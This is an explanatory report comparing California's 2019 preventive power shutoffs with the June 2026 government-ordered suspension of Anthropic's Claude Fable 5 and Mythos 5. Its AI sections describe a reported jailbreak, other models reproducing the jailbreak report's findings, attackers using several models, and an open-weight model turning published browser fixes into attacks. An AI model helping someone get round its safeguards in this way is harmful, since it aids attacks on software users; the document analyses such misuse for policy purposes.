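# When and how to suspend a widely used AI service before harm occurs

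## Switching off a service before it causes harm: two cases

A pre-emptive suspension is the switching off of a working service to prevent a feared harm that has not yet happened. Nearly everyone using the service may be doing nothing dangerous, but they lose it because its operator or a public authority has judged that leaving it on is the greater risk. Electric utilities in California have made this judgement since 2003, cutting power in places where their own lines might start a wildfire. The same kind of decision was made about AI models in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models from every customer three days after their release.

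Stopping a service also causes harm. A house without electricity may also have no running water, no telephone and no working breathing machine. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's investor-owned utilities, accepts that they may cut the power as a last resort. But its *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) describes the result as "an entirely separate set of safety concerns". The harm falls hardest on dependent users, meaning people who would be harmed, not just inconvenienced, if they lost the service at short notice. The harm is also much easier to see than the benefit, because people can count the houses that lost power but not the fires that never started.

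### What separates a suspension from other stoppages

The reason for stopping a service matters a good deal when judging the decision, even though the result looks much the same to users whatever the reason.

On 9 October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) pre-emptively cut the power across 35 Californian counties. Its website then failed for most of the time that the power was off, as a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) judge found in the *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021). Nobody had decided to take the website down, so customers had to cope with a deliberate suspension and an accidental outage at once.

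A planned retirement usually has a date and a successor, and it is not motivated by fear of imminent danger. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), introduced Claude Mythos 5 as an upgrade for organisations that already used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Someone who orders a service suspended before it causes harm has only a forecast to go on, whereas a recall comes after harm. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016 because batteries in some handsets had caught fire, so the company had fires to investigate and a known defect to look for.

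A company can also decide not to release a product. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Anthropic at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release and gave it only to a chosen group. People outside that group may have been disappointed, but they lost nothing because none of their work depended on the model.

An operator can take milder measures than a full stop. A restriction keeps the service running but removes some functions, users or regions. An AI provider can also use a rollback, which replaces the current model with an earlier version, or a fallback, a weaker or safer model that handles the requests the main one no longer serves. Whether a measure is a restriction or a suspension depends partly on whether it is viewed from the operator's side or the user's. When a utility cuts power to a valley, it has restricted its service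 by region, but the people in the valley have no service.

### How power lines start fires

Electricity mostly starts wildfires by arcing, which happens when current jumps through air or across a poor contact and gives off intense heat. The best-known case is a live wire that breaks and falls. A wire lying on the ground may draw too little current to trip a fuse or circuit breaker. According to Texas A&M's *How Do Powerlines Cause Wildfires?*, these devices fail to cut the power in up to 30% of cases in which a single live wire breaks and falls. The wire can then arc in the grass for tens of minutes, often until a customer reports an outage. Other fires begin when a branch bridges two wires, when two wires slap together and throw off burning metal, or when a worn part sparks for a long time before it fails.

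Wind makes several of these faults more likely at the same time. *Distribution feeder caused wildfires* (2025) explains that wind can push sagging wires into each other, and that trees or leaning poles can also force them together. Dry vegetation underneath can then catch fire.

Every one of these mechanisms needs a live line. With the power off, wind may still bring down a wire, but the wire can't start a fire in any of these ways. After a shutoff from 23 to 25 October 2019, PG&E crews inspected about 7,800 miles of dead circuits and found 26 cases of damage or hazard. Nobody can say how many of these would have started a fire had the lines been live, but they show that the wind was damaging the network, or exposing it to damage, while the power was off. This is why crews must inspect the lines and repair what they find before restoring power, even after the wind drops.

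### California, October and November 2019

Preventive power shutoffs, officially called public safety power shutoffs (PSPS) in California, began on a small scale. Over 26 and 27 October 2003, Southern California Edison (SCE) cut off about 4,000 customers around Idyllwild for 26 hours under a temporary programme for rural areas where bark beetles had killed large numbers of trees. According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the company acted on its own initiative and obtained the regulator's authorisation some time later. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) carried out a limited number of shutoffs between 2013 and 2018. After the wildfires of 2017 and 2018, some of which utility equipment had ignited, the companies used shutoffs far more readily. In May 2019 the CPUC issued detailed guidelines on how to conduct them, though it had not yet dealt with shutoffs on a mass scale.

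That autumn brought 13 of them in eight weeks.

| Utility | Shutoffs | First and last day (2019) | Customer accounts cut off | Largest single shutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 5 | 5 October to 21 November | 1,942,549 | 967,700 |
| SCE | 6 | 2 October to 26 November | 183,259 | 126,364 |
| SDG&E | 2 | 10 October to 1 November | 28,098 | 27,703 |
| All three | 13 | 2 October to 26 November | 2,153,906 | 967,700 |

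These figures come from the CPUC's list of the individual shutoffs. An account is generally a household or a business, and the list counts it each time it lost power, so fewer than 2.15 million separate accounts were affected. The number of people affected was higher than the number of accounts. At an emergency meeting on 18 October, the CPUC (2019) said the shutoffs in the week of 7 October had affected up to 700,000 accounts, serving about 2 million residents. The total of 2,153,906 includes 76,978 accounts serving people who depended on electricity for medical needs.

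PG&E accounts for nine-tenths of the total, and most of that comes from two shutoffs. The first began on 9 October and cut off 735,440 accounts, with power back by 12 October. A smaller shutoff, from 23 to 25 October, affected 178,800 accounts in 17 counties. PG&E reported that it restored most of these customers in under ten hours once the weather had passed, which suggests that the length of the outage depended more on the wind than on the repair work. The largest shutoff of the season began on 26 October and cut off 967,700 accounts in 30 counties. Sources differ on when it ended. The regulator's list gives 29 October, a date the regulator revised from the utility's own report, while the CPUC judge's decision gives 1 November. The judge found that many of the affected customers were without power for nearly a week.

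PG&E also had many problems keeping people informed about the shutoffs. Its warnings had told customers to look for details on its website, which failed on 9 October. Its online outage maps were inaccurate, and its public safety partners at times could not access the secure portals it used to share data with them. Over the three October shutoffs, PG&E gave about 50,000 customers no advance notice. About 1,100 of them were medical baseline customers, who have registered with the utility as needing power for a medical reason.

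The other two companies, SCE and SDG&E, also had problems. When the CPUC (2021) closed its investigation, it found that SCE had published maps of the affected areas that people could not read and had failed to provide information in languages other than English. It faulted SDG&E on narrower points, such as not having adequate round-the-clock contacts at critical facilities. These failures later led to financial penalties and remedies.

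The CPUC's criticism went beyond broken websites and poor maps to the shutoff decisions themselves. It found that all three utilities had, to different degrees, failed to give reasonable consideration to the dangers that the shutoffs would cause. They had examined the fire risk carefully but had given much less thought to what would happen in the houses without power.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

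Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and when its safeguards flagged a request on a risky topic such as cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. By Anthropic's figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing.

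Two days later, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which gives the fullest account of what followed.

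Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time to say Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and gave no further details. Both models were still running when the deadline passed. The company received the formal directive at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm. The shutdown came less than five hours after the written order, and customers had less notice than the company.

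The directive was an export control that ordered Anthropic to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Cutting off everyone was the only way it could be sure of complying.

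Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters later saw a copy, and its report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, quoted a general fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible, since a letter can name a danger without giving evidence for it. Anthropic guessed that the jailbreak was behind the order and disputed that the jailbreak was serious. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter had come from the Commerce Department, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

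Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with an additional safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

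Anthropic's posts date Fable 5's return to 1 July, after the public had been without it for about 19 days. The Next Web's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026) described Fable 5 as still offline on 27 June. Some pages give a different date. For example, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) incorrectly dates the return to about 18 June, after a six-day shutdown.

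A further change in July was a commercial decision unrelated to the security dispute, though the two can be confused. Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would soon leave its ordinary subscriptions and require separate payment, and after complaints it postponed the change from 8 July to 12 July, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported.

### How far each case fits

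The Californian shutoffs fit the definition closely. The electricity service was working, and the utilities cut it deliberately before the fires they feared had started. Millions of people had relied on electricity all their lives, and the utilities could not offer a reduced service to customers on the lines they shut off. The utilities made the decision themselves, under rules the regulator had written in advance. They were also familiar with this type of harm, because power lines had started fires that burned Californian towns in the two preceding years. They had to guess where and when a fire might start, but had little doubt that one could.

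The Fable case also involved a working service that was stopped because of a feared harm. Although Anthropic called the order a recall, it said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result, and the government's letter concerned what foreign users might do. The case is a weaker match in other respects. The government ordered the suspension and Anthropic objected, so the episode reveals little about how a company would weigh such a decision for itself. The model was also only three days old, so very few people can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" refers to how many could use it. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, which already stood in for it on risky topics and had been Anthropic's best public model the week before. The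 case is therefore good evidence of how an AI service stops at short notice, but it offers little evidence of what happens to people who cannot do without one.

A closer match to the utilities would be an AI provider that chose to switch off a long-established service because it feared large-scale harm. Anthropic did the reverse in June 2026, when it turned down requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Facebook's face-recognition system, which had suggested names for people in users' photographs for about a decade, is a partial precedent. Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down, citing concerns about the technology's place in society. The AI service was established and Meta itself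 decided to end it, but the decision followed years of privacy complaints and lawsuits, and no sudden danger forced the timing. The shutdown therefore resembled a planned retirement at least as much as a utility cutting power ahead of a windstorm.

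## How far AI models resemble power lines

AI has offered no close precedent for a utility's preventive power shutoff, so anyone planning to suspend an AI service has to borrow experience from elsewhere. California's utilities have plenty of it. Borrowing it relies on an argument from analogy, which starts with features that two things share, takes something further that people have learned about one of them, and infers that it holds for the other as well. Here the argument runs:

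1. A few companies run a service that many people depend on.
2. The service can itself cause a disaster.
3. Nobody can remove that danger soon.
4. The company that runs the service can switch it off.
5. So what people have learned from switching off electricity also applies to AI.

Utilities learned from shutoffs how stopping a service harms people, for instance what happens to customers who get no warning. Those lessons should apply wherever people depend on an AI model, because losing a service they need harms them whatever the reason. But utilities also learned how much danger they can remove by cutting the power, and that depends on how the danger works. Models and power lines differ a great deal in this respect, mostly in ways that make an AI suspension harder to justify.

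### Joseph's case study of 2023

The comparison is older than the Fable suspension. *Case study: Safety standards on California utilities to prevent wildfires* (Coby Joseph, 2023) traced how California came to regulate the fire risk from its utilities, so that people designing safety standards for AI companies could learn from it. Joseph was answering Holden Karnofsky's call for proposals for such case studies, and spent about 65 hours on research, interviews and writing. The four interviewees were a Stanford legal scholar who advises the state on wildfire risk, a former deputy director of the state's wildfire safety office, the legal strategist of a group that represents electricity customers, and Joseph's father, a former president of a law firm. This research is enough for an informed history, but not to test which rules worked.

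Joseph listed eight possible similarities between the two industries. Several concern the danger: a few companies create it, nobody can eliminate it in the short to medium term, and it has grown quickly while its size and sources remained uncertain. The cost and value of the remedies were also unclear. The others concern regulation. Safety standards work partly like licences, safety measures can cost the public money, and the companies have reputations to protect. Joseph warned that some of these might be differences, and a footnote adds that the small number of companies "may or may not be a parallel" for AI.

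The study is about safety standards in general, but its finding about dependence is the most relevant to switching off an AI service. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety issues safety certificates to utilities. Refusing one could damage the utility's finances and raise electricity prices, so Joseph thought officials might be reluctant to do it. In the first year or two of the new system, regulators approved seriously deficient safety plans on the condition that the utilities would improve. Joseph suggested that governments and businesses could get into the same position if they came to depend on AI systems.

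The June 2026 order did not test this, since the model was three days old. Officials would probably have hesitated longer over a model that their own agencies had used for years.

### A danger without an end date

Neither industry can get rid of its danger soon. Joseph found no simple and affordable way to stop utility equipment from starting fires, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

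A utility can tolerate a permanent wildfire risk because the risk is highest only for short periods. Forecasters can predict the dry, windy weather that raises it, and that weather passes within days. The utility cuts the power for those days and leaves the lines on for the rest of the year.

Unlike a power shutoff, the Fable suspension had no natural end. It lasted until Anthropic had trained the additional safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had agreed to lift the controls. Somebody had to decide that the model was safe enough, and on 12 June nobody could have told users when that would happen. This makes suspending an AI service harder to justify than shutting off power. A suspension is easier to justify if the operator fears one specific fault and can name the repair that would end the suspension. If the operator fears that somebody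 will eventually find some jailbreak, that fear will be just as reasonable a year later, and there is no obvious point at which to switch the model back on.

A few AI dangers do pass on their own. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack is most useful after the fix is published and before users receive the update, so a suspension covering that period would have a clear end. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it privately, so no company can suspend it.

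### Attackers adapt and the wind does not

Power lines can cause a disaster without human involvement. According to CPUC's *Wildfire and Wildfire Safety*, utility equipment has historically caused fewer than 10% of reported wildfires, but power lines account for roughly half of the most destructive fires in California's history. The harm that officials feared from Fable 5 required someone who wanted to cause it, and that person can respond to a suspension.

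*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows why it matters that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may study the defences first. In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000. An attacker who sees that B is heavily guarded can choose A instead, so guarding heavily against B may be a mistake even though B is more likely to succeed.

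But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will turn to A the four times in ten that it won't. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding lightly against both saves 576,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) also found, in *Nature plays with dice*, that the best way to divide a limited defence budget among sites depends on whether the threat comes from chance or from an adversary.

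Withdrawing a single model is much like guarding only against B, and it helps most when attackers have no second plan. Attackers can also postpone an attack until the model returns, whereas the danger from a storm ends once it has crossed the switched-off power lines. However, a provider known for acting quickly might deter some attackers. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence matters in security but has no role in the analysis of ordinary equipment failures.

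Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured how criminals responded when the authorities shut down websites selling attacks that flood a victim's site with traffic until it fails. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest of these services. Over half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. Worldwide attack volume fell by 20–40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second round of seizures in May 2023 seems to have had little effect.

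The returning sites lost 80–90% of their visitors, so the disruption was real. The comparison is a little unfair to AI providers, because the owners of these sites wanted to reopen them, whereas a company suspending its own model would keep it off. The comparison does hold for customers, who look for another supplier in both cases.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives similar examples from police action against malware networks. Police took down one network, Bumblebee, in May 2024, and it was back by October. Uren still thinks such operations are worthwhile because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods, and compares the work to mowing a lawn. An AI suspension could gain time in the same way, but that is a weaker justification than a utility has for cutting the power, which removes nearly all the danger from its lines until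 the wind drops.

### Other models stay available

A line without power almost never starts a fire. The Eaton fire, which began near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, is the exception. It killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged over 9,000 homes and businesses, according to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026). AP's *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19* reported that county investigators traced the fire to sparks from an idle transmission tower. The line had carried no power for more than 50 years. The South Pasadenan reported that the head of the utility's parent company had called induction a leading theory, meaning that live lines nearby had produced a current in the idle one. If so, the idle line was dangerous only because the nearby lines still carried power.

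When one AI model is suspended, others nearly always remain available, like neighbouring power lines left on. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's jailbreak report. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the downloadable Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check. If the result is right, attackers could still have used other models to do everything in the Amazon report. A suspension would do more to stop them if the jailbreak unlocked something only the suspended model could do. Anthropic has since proposed judging a jailbreak partly by its "capability gain", meaning how far it takes a user beyond the tools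 already available.

Downloadable models, also called open-weight models, largely determine how long a leading model has abilities that others lack. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight models with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Its tests included 70 short security tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks.

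| Measured by | When | Ability tested | How far downloadable models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on private ones, probably in part because public questions end up in training data. AISI also cautioned that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

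These months count from the closed model's release, not its suspension. A provider that withdraws a model in its first week may keep a new ability from becoming widely available for half a year. If it waits six months, a downloadable equivalent may already exist, and many more people will depend on the original. So suspending an AI model tends to become harder to justify as the model gets older.

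Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems instead. But he values police takedowns for the delay and trouble they cause, which suggests a less absolute answer. AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. On that view, a suspension can be worthwhile, mainly if people use the months to repair vulnerable systems.

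A Californian household can't connect to another company's grid when PG&E cuts its power, but many AI users can open an account with a different provider the same day, even if the replacement suits some of them badly. This makes suspending a model easier to justify, because ordinary users lose less. But the ability to switch helps the people the suspension is meant to stop just as much, and some of them already use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise noted that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

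Some of the alternatives also have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which the downloadable GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or risky biology tasks it received. People who switch to such a model are no longer covered by the original provider's safeguards or monitoring. This displaced risk counts against a suspension.

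Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, neither the developer nor anyone else can switch the model off, so for these models the analogy with a utility fails at the fourth step.

### The record of past harm

Utilities know much more than AI companies do about how often their service causes harm. From June 2014 to the end of 2017, PG&E reported 1,552 fires involving its equipment, SCE 347 and SDG&E 115, according to The Press Democrat's *California utility equipment sparked more than 2,000 fires in over three years*. The regulator could see from these reports that most of the fires began when lines touched vegetation or otherwise malfunctioned.

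AI providers have published nothing comparable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage and large data thefts. But Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers. The safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 had also been on general release for only about two months of the period covered.

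To weigh the harm of stopping a service against the harm of continuing it, a decision-maker needs some idea of how likely the feared harm is. Without a record of past incidents, an AI provider will find it harder than a utility to defend a suspension with numbers, but that doesn't mean it should wait until it has one. Joseph, who also found that legal liability influenced utilities more than penalties did, concluded that utilities tended to take the risk of rare, extreme fires too lightly until they had experienced one. Regulators also generally didn't impose much stricter rules until a company had caused a disaster, even after fires that in hindsight look like warnings. Good records did not prevent this. PG&E had reported its 1,552 fires by the end of 2017, and in November 2018 its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

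## What preventive power shutoffs cost the people cut off

California's utilities report the fires their equipment starts, but much less is recorded about the harm from shutoffs. Researchers have had to estimate it from hospital visits, crash reports and economic models, often for the autumn of 2019 alone. Shutoffs cost money because businesses lose output, food and medicine spoil, and people buy equipment to prepare for the next outage. They also put people in danger because medical devices stop, phones fail, and people turn to generators and candles, which are also dangerous.

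### What the regulator heard in 2009

All of these harms came up a decade before California's largest shutoffs. SDG&E wanted to cut power during Southern California's strong, dry Santa Ana winds. In 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission set out the company's case and the objections of its opponents, who included phone companies, water and school districts, and advocates for consumers and disabled people.

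SDG&E estimated that 902 medical baseline customers lived in the areas it might cut off, and that 590 of them relied on life-support equipment. The opponents said many of these people would have to leave home in a long outage, which is risky for anyone seriously ill. SDG&E offered free transport, but patients or their insurers would have to pay for any hospital care.

The water districts said that 39 critical pump stations in those areas had no backup power. With the pumps off, homes and fire crews would have only the water already in tanks and small reservoirs, and a fire could use that up within hours. The districts estimated that permanent generators would cost $8 million. SDG&E offered six portable generators for them to share, although its own reconstruction of past weather showed that it would have cut power to more than 30 of the stations at once in October 2007.

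Phone and cable companies said their networks could start to fail for many customers after 4 to 12 hours, as batteries ran down and generators ran out of fuel. Many home phones would stop working immediately, because cordless handsets need mains power and AT&T's figures suggested that about 37% of households had no other kind on their landlines. People might be unable to report a fire or receive an evacuation notice on the days when fires spread fastest. So although a shutoff removes one cause of fire, it can slow the response to fires that start some other way.

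SDG&E argued that a typical shutoff would disrupt people's lives far less than a firestorm. It applied its rules to about eight years of weather records and found that it would have cut power on 14 days, to an average of 9,475 customers for an average of 13 hours. California's later shutoffs were much larger and longer.

### How many people lost power, and for how long

Vilgalys (2023), in *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*, compiled the reports that the three large utilities had filed after each shutoff. Adding up those figures, and dividing the hours lost by the number of accounts, gives these totals:

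| Year | Accounts cut off | Customer-hours without power | Average hours per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17,000 | 0.7 million | 39 |
| 2018 | 68,000 | 2.6 million | 38 |
| 2019 | 2.23 million | 118 million | 53 |
| 2020 | 975,000 | 33 million | 34 |
| 2021 | 197,000 | 9 million | 46 |

Repeat outages again count separately. *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes* (Harding, Tarr and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower average of 46 hours for 2019, still more than three times SDG&E's forecast and far longer than the 4 to 12 hours the phone companies could promise. In late 2019 the three utilities cut off nearly 77,000 medically dependent accounts, far more than the 902 customers SDG&E had counted in its own territory.

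Shutoffs then became much rarer for a few years. *De-energization as maladaptation* (Burrows, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) counted 172,566 customers in 23 shutoffs between October 2021 and September 2024, with two-thirds of those customers in the last three months of 2021. But in January 2025, millions of people in Southern California had no power, many of them because of preventive shutoffs, according to *Beneath the smoke*, an article on the health effects of that month's Los Angeles fires. By September, Baustin had reported in *California's blackout dilemma* (2025) that shutoffs were rising again across the state.

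These totals also leave out fast-trip outages, in which automatic equipment cuts the power within a fraction of a second when something touches a line. Utilities also use these to prevent fires, but customers get little or no warning. Type Investigations' *Lights Out* (2025) found that rural communities had 600% more of them than urban and suburban areas, and that the outages affected more customers in 2024 than in any earlier year. Burrows and colleagues suggest that shutoffs may have declined partly because utilities moved to other ways of cutting the power.

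### Estimates in dollars

The best-known estimate is by Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy programme at Stanford University. He put the loss from the shutoff that began on 9 October 2019 at $65 million for households alone, or $2.5 billion with small businesses included. *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*, a news story archived by News Sniffer, reports that Wara left out large commercial and industrial customers because the affected areas were mostly suburban, rural or steep. Transport Topics' *Massive California Blackout Could Prevent Fires but at Big Cost* gave the figure as $2.6 billion for a two-day blackout.

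Small businesses account for more than 97% of the $2.5 billion upper estimate. The household share is less than $100 for each account that lost power that week, which might cover a fridge full of food but not a hotel room or a generator. Wara used a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculator based on surveys of what outages cost utility customers. Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk (2023) caution in *Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation* that such surveys tend to be poorly suited to long outages over large areas. KQED later gave the same range, $65 million to $2.5 billion, for the shutoffs at the end of October, which affected a different set of customers. The range is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

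Other economists based their estimates on how much electricity customers went without. Catherine Wolfram of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a cost of about $1 billion for a loss of about 100,000 megawatt-hours, according to ExpertFile's *Economic cost of PG&E blackouts estimated at $1 billion*. That values each kilowatt-hour at about $10, many times its retail price, because a business without power loses sales as well as electricity. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that considers PG&E's shutoffs far more costly than they are worth, later used the economic value of electricity to estimate a cost of $850 million to $1.7 billion for 9 to 12 October, or roughly $1,100 to $2,300 for each of the 750,000 customers in its calculation.

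Horing and colleagues instead modelled how the 2019 shutoffs affected each county's whole economy. They estimated how much electricity each county had lost, then calculated how output, prices and household welfare would adjust. The worst-hit counties lost up to 10% of the electricity they would normally have used between September and December. Not counting any benefit from avoided fires, the estimated welfare loss reached 1% in Nevada County, in the Sierra Nevada foothills, and about 0.5% in several others. The model may understate the disruption because it treats a few days with no electricity as a slightly smaller supply over the whole season, and a restaurant, for example, can cope with 5% less power much more easily than with a freezer that has no power.

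None of these figures includes the cost of medical harm, and the estimates for single shutoffs leave out the money people spend between outages. In *Blackouts may cost state $2.6 billion, I-Team investigates*, Wolfram told Noyes that having to buy a backup generator is "basically like a tax" on doing business in California. *When the lights go out* (Zanocco, Flora and colleagues, 2021) found that living through shutoffs also made California households more likely to plan on buying solar panels and batteries.

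### Effects on health

Home medical equipment rarely has enough battery power for a two-day outage. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) notes that backup batteries generally last less than 12 hours. Those in oxygen concentrators, which many people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) depend on, often last only 3 to 4 hours.

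Their study, published in October 2026, is the newest on shutoffs and health. It covers emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions among adults in 1,504 Californian zip codes from 2013 to 2019, including 6.7 million for respiratory illness. For each patient, the researchers checked whether the patient's zip code had a shutoff on the day of the visit or admission, and compared that day with the same weekdays in the same month. Comparing patients with themselves rules out the effect of traits that stay constant over a month, such as age, income or a long-term illness.

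On days when a shutoff cut power to more than 593 customers in a zip code, the odds of a respiratory visit were 6% higher (95% confidence interval 2% to 11%), and the odds of a visit for COPD were 29% higher (15% to 44%). Smoke added to the effect, perhaps partly because air filters need electricity. When wildfire smoke also increased moderately, the odds of a respiratory visit were 16% higher than on a day with neither smoke nor a shutoff. The researchers found no increase in visits for heart disease or psychiatric illness, and no increase in visits of any kind after smaller shutoffs.

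The study's data did not show whether a particular patient had lost power, or had already left home to find it elsewhere. This is a serious problem for smaller shutoffs, because most people in the zip code still had electricity. The lack of a visible effect from small shutoffs is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

*Emergency Department Visits During the Fall 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoff Events* (Harding, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,312 county-days (one county on one day), of which 497 had a shutoff. On the worst quarter of those days, when more than 17% of a county's households were without power, people aged 65 and over made 15 more emergency visits per 100,000 (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 21.4), about a tenth above their usual rate. Visits by the whole population rose by 2.5 per 100,000, which could have been chance, and visits by children under five did not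 change.

This study did find more visits involving heart disease and mental illness. One likely reason for the disagreement is that it counted a diagnosis anywhere on a patient's record, while Wilner and colleagues counted only the main one. A patient with heart disease who came in short of breath could therefore add to the heart total in this study but not in theirs. The county comparison is also the weaker design because it cannot show that the extra patients came from homes without power. Both studies found more respiratory visits, but they don't independently confirm each other because they drew on the same state hospital records and both include autumn 2019.

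Neither study counted deaths at home, and it is hard to establish that a shutoff caused any individual death. PSE Healthy Energy's *Preventing Wildfires with Power Outages* (2021) cites Robert Mardis of El Dorado County as an example of the danger to people who depend on powered medical devices. Mardis used oxygen and died soon after the power went off in October 2019, but the county's autopsy attributed his death to coronary artery disease.

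### Generators, candles and dark traffic lights

The opponents in 2009 warned that SDG&E would remove one source of fire and create many others, as people without electricity lit candles, camp stoves and barbecues or ran poorly maintained generators. Generators also give off carbon monoxide, and a consumer group cited a study that implicated portable generators in 96% of carbon monoxide poisonings after two Florida hurricanes in 2004. Their owners may store gallons of fuel in the path of a wildfire. If someone connects a generator to the house wiring without isolating it from the grid, it can send current back into the lines the utility has switched off, which could electrocute a repair worker or start the kind of fire the shutoff was meant to prevent.

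SDG&E thought its opponents were exaggerating. It cited state figures for 2003 to 2007, when generators started 71 of California's 55,636 equipment-related fires, and grills and barbecues started 243. But most Californians had power for nearly all of those five years and little reason to run a generator. The figures show that such fires are rare in ordinary times, but they don't measure how common the fires become when a million households lose power in a windstorm.

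The hospital studies do not settle how much shutoffs harm the people cut off. Harding and colleagues found about 2 more injury visits per 100,000 people on the worst shutoff days, but their injury category excludes burns and carbon monoxide poisoning.

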